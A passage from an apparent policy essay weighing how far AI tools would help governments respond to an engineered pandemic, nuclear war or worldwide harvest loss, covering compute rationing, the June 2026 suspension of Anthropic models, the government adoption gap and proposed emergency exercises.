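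AI companies have since rationed their services even without a disaster. In June 2026 Google limited how much Meta and other clients could use its Gemini models because it lacked computing capacity (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). Meta had used Gemini to remove scams and harmful content. The shortage may be easing. In late November the newsletter *AI* reported that SpaceX had cut its rental price for advanced chips from $15.50 to about $11 (Parekh, 2026).

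The order in which a supplier serves its customers matters more than the average shortage. For example, suppose governments use 10 per cent of a supplier's computing capacity, other customers use 70 per cent and 20 per cent is idle. If governments suddenly need five times as much, the supplier can serve them by using the idle capacity and cutting other customers' use by 29 per cent. If the catastrophe also destroyed half of the supplier's data centres, governments would need all the remaining capacity, and other customers, such as hospitals and banks, would get nothing.

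Poor countries would have little control over the outcome. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space in June 2025, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent. Most governments would therefore depend on computers subject to another country's laws.

That dependence became a problem on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials were apparently worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that day. Buying access through a cloud company did not protect customers. LBC reported that, according to Amazon, Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the models from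 "all users in all regions".

American organisations got access back first. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 had it by 27 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so an emergency agency could have switched to one of them. But the controls lasted 18 days, and an epidemic that doubles every three days grows 64-fold in that time.

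A government can also cut off its own access to AI models. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the Pentagon's contract terms, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

Governments could agree on emergency access to AI before they need it. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance for crises that AI causes, and cites a 2016 amendment to the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which negotiators had drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it. Governments could use the same approach to decide who gets computing power in a pandemic. A country under severe pressure might still break the agreement, so a local copy of a model would remain a sensible backup.

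### Three catastrophes compared

Nobody can test how AI would perform in these scenarios, so the table is a judgement based on what each tool needs.

| Scenario | AI functions likely to work | AI functions likely to fail or mislead | What would probably limit the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Genetic analysis, sewage surveillance, translation, planning | Forecasts based on earlier diseases | Decisions on restrictions, then supplies and staff |
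| Nuclear exchange | In countries hit, little beyond local models; elsewhere, satellite mapping and planning if suppliers survive | Forecasts of weather and crops | Delivery in countries hit; trade elsewhere |
| Sudden worldwide loss of harvests | Nearly everything that runs on computers | Predictions of crop yields | Sharing food between countries, then producing other foods |

An engineered pandemic is the closest of these to past experience. The main difference is that an attacker could infect many people in several cities at once. A natural outbreak that starts with one person needs about ten doublings to reach 1,000 people, which takes 30 days if cases double every three days. A government facing an attack that infected 1,000 people at the start would lose that month. AI surveillance that detected the outbreak five days sooner would still be very valuable, but it would recover only five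 of the 30 lost days.

Eva's method would probably work better than most forecasts, because it learned from new test results rather than past diseases. But its advantage came from differences between groups of travellers, which would shrink if a pathogen were released in many countries at once. Once officials knew about the disease, slow decisions and equipment shortages would limit the response, as they did in 2020.

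In a nuclear war, the countries hit could lose the electricity and networks that their AI tools need. Other countries might keep both but lose suppliers based in the countries at war. They would then face a change in the weather with no precedent in any AI model's training data. Jehn describes research in which cooling starts within weeks, affects both hemispheres and is worst after two or three years. Ross reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that scientists disagree about how severe the cooling would be. Much depends on how well modern cities burn, and estimates range from no nuclear winter to a certainty of one.

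Food might then matter more than accurate forecasts. Jehn compares two groups of studies. In one, all food trade stops and countries adapt little, and famine could kill more people than the war. In the other, trade continues and countries quickly change what they grow and eat, which might prevent many or even all of those deaths. Jehn concludes that known technology could produce enough food, and that the main obstacles are cooperation, trade and distribution. That conclusion comes from models, and it warrants some caution because his submission had extensive input from an organisation that works on emergency foods.

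A worldwide loss of harvests from another cause, such as a huge volcanic eruption, would leave most computers running. AI could estimate yields from satellite images and plan where to move crops. But researchers have not calibrated crop models for the light levels of a nuclear winter, and the same problem would arise if volcanic dust blocked as much sunlight. AI could also help find the poorest households for cash aid, as it did in Togo, but cash helps only if somebody has food to sell.

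World food stocks would last about nine months, according to a study that Jehn cites. If the harvest falls by a share *h*, and people share the stocks evenly and eat as before,

months until stocks run out = 9 / *h*

Food reserves would last 18 months if production fell by half and 10 months if it fell by 90 per cent, but in practice countries would not share them evenly. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) models failures at major producers of wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, and assumes that each economy feeds its own people first. In the model, economies were vulnerable mainly because they depended on imports and produced little per head, and neither larger reserves nor redirected trade was enough alone to protect them. By contrast, *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) argues that the United States, a rich producer, has reserves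 that would buy time to produce food without farming, even with no foreign trade.

### The argument for building protective tools first

The evidence from floods and COVID-19 covers only tools that existed at the time. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the strongest argument that future AI could do much more. They propose speeding up the development of three kinds of tools before the dangers arrive. Some would improve judgement, for example by forecasting new threats. Others would help rivals cooperate by negotiating for them or checking that they keep to a treaty. The rest would defend against particular dangers, for example by screening orders for genetic material that could be used to make a pandemic virus.

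The argument depends on timing. Suppose AI that can help someone design a dangerous virus arrives in month 24 and good screening arrives in month 27. Bringing the screening forward by four months would close the three-month gap. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think such gains are realistic because the market neglects some useful tools. People can speed up their development by collecting training data, writing tests, making the tools easier to use or persuading companies to allocate computing power to them. They can do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require many others to agree.

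They also expect skilled mental work to become abundant, which would make new kinds of response possible. A contact-tracing app, for example, could give each person advice based on detailed information about their exposure. Earlier disasters can offer no evidence of whether this works. Progress since 2025 supports this part of the argument. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed about half the time at technical tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

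Of these tools, screening could prevent an engineered pandemic altogether, and checking food stocks might reassure exporters who would otherwise ban sales because they expect others to do so. Better judgement is harder to verify. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that people will trust AI forecasters with strong general track records, but those records will come mostly from ordinary questions, such as those about elections and inflation. A forecaster that answers these well may still misjudge a nuclear crisis.

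### Slow adoption and its two bad endings

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) worries that the US government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI, and describes two ways this could end badly. The government could never catch up and become largely unable to respond to serious threats, which she calls "state capacity collapse". Or a crisis could push it to adopt powerful systems in a hurry, with little testing and weak bargaining power over suppliers. She recommends gradual adoption now, along with backup staff and guaranteed access to the best models in a crisis.

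The US health department has already rushed adoption on a smaller scale, launching HHS Protect before completing basic security checks. Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of outside experts who could join the government quickly. That should help, but during the emergency the government would still have to approve and buy their tools and train staff to use them.

Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that the gap will keep growing. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has accelerated but is still concentrated in a few large agencies. Gallup finds that use by federal and state workers has grown rapidly, though the public sector still trails the leading private industries. Government staff seem to be catching up in everyday use, which is easier than redesigning how an agency buys supplies or pays claims.

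Slow purchasing could still leave agencies far behind. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues and an agency takes 18 months to buy a model, the length will double five times, and the newest models will be able to complete tasks 32 times as long as the agency's model can. This matters only for work that needs the newest models, so an agency that wants to translate flood warnings may lose very little.

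### Attackers, spare staff and politics

Many protective tools also help attackers. According to Anthropic, the technique behind the June 2026 order was essentially to ask Fable to read some software and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. An attacker could exploit the flaws it finds. Building the defensive tool first therefore helps only if defenders also use it first. Even if 95 per cent of the companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that tools for cooperation could also help a small group seize and keep power.

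AI can also reduce a government's ability to cope if managers use it to save money by cutting staff. Suppose 100 people run an emergency office, and AI lets 60 do the same work. If all 100 stay, the office can handle about 167 per cent of its old workload in a crisis. If the office cuts 40 jobs and then loses its AI supplier, it can handle only 60 per cent. Vaintrob's call for backup staff addresses this risk, but a finance ministry would have to pay for people the office does not need on an ordinary day.

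Leaders may still use either kind of preparation badly. Vaintrob accepts that poor judgement, polarisation and short-term incentives also affect how a government responds. This objection seems strongest for the loss of harvests, because an exporting country with a perfect forecast could decide to keep its grain. AI could still help by finding an agreement that leaves all countries better off, if their leaders want one.

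### Exercises that could settle part of the dispute

Governments could test some of these claims without waiting for a catastrophe. They could give 60 emergency teams a simulated disaster unlike any in the historical record, and randomly assign 20 to work without AI, 20 to have it throughout, and 20 to lose it halfway through. If Forethought is right, the teams that kept AI should make better decisions than those without it, even on unfamiliar problems. If the teams that lost it did worse than those that never had it, the worry about dependence would be justified.

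A second exercise could put officials from countries that export and import food into groups. Half the groups would receive software that proposes deals and verified figures on one another's food stocks, and the organisers would count how many groups in each half banned exports. People behave differently when their own families are hungry, so the results would probably be too optimistic. But if the software failed to prevent bans even in an exercise, governments would have little reason to rely on it in a famine.

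Published records would also help. AI suppliers could publish whom they would serve first in an emergency and how much capacity they have reserved. Agencies that used Fable could report how long they took to switch to another model in June 2026 and what stopped working in the meantime. Developers of AI forecasters could register predictions in advance and publish separate scores for unusual events, which would show how quickly accuracy falls as events become rarer.
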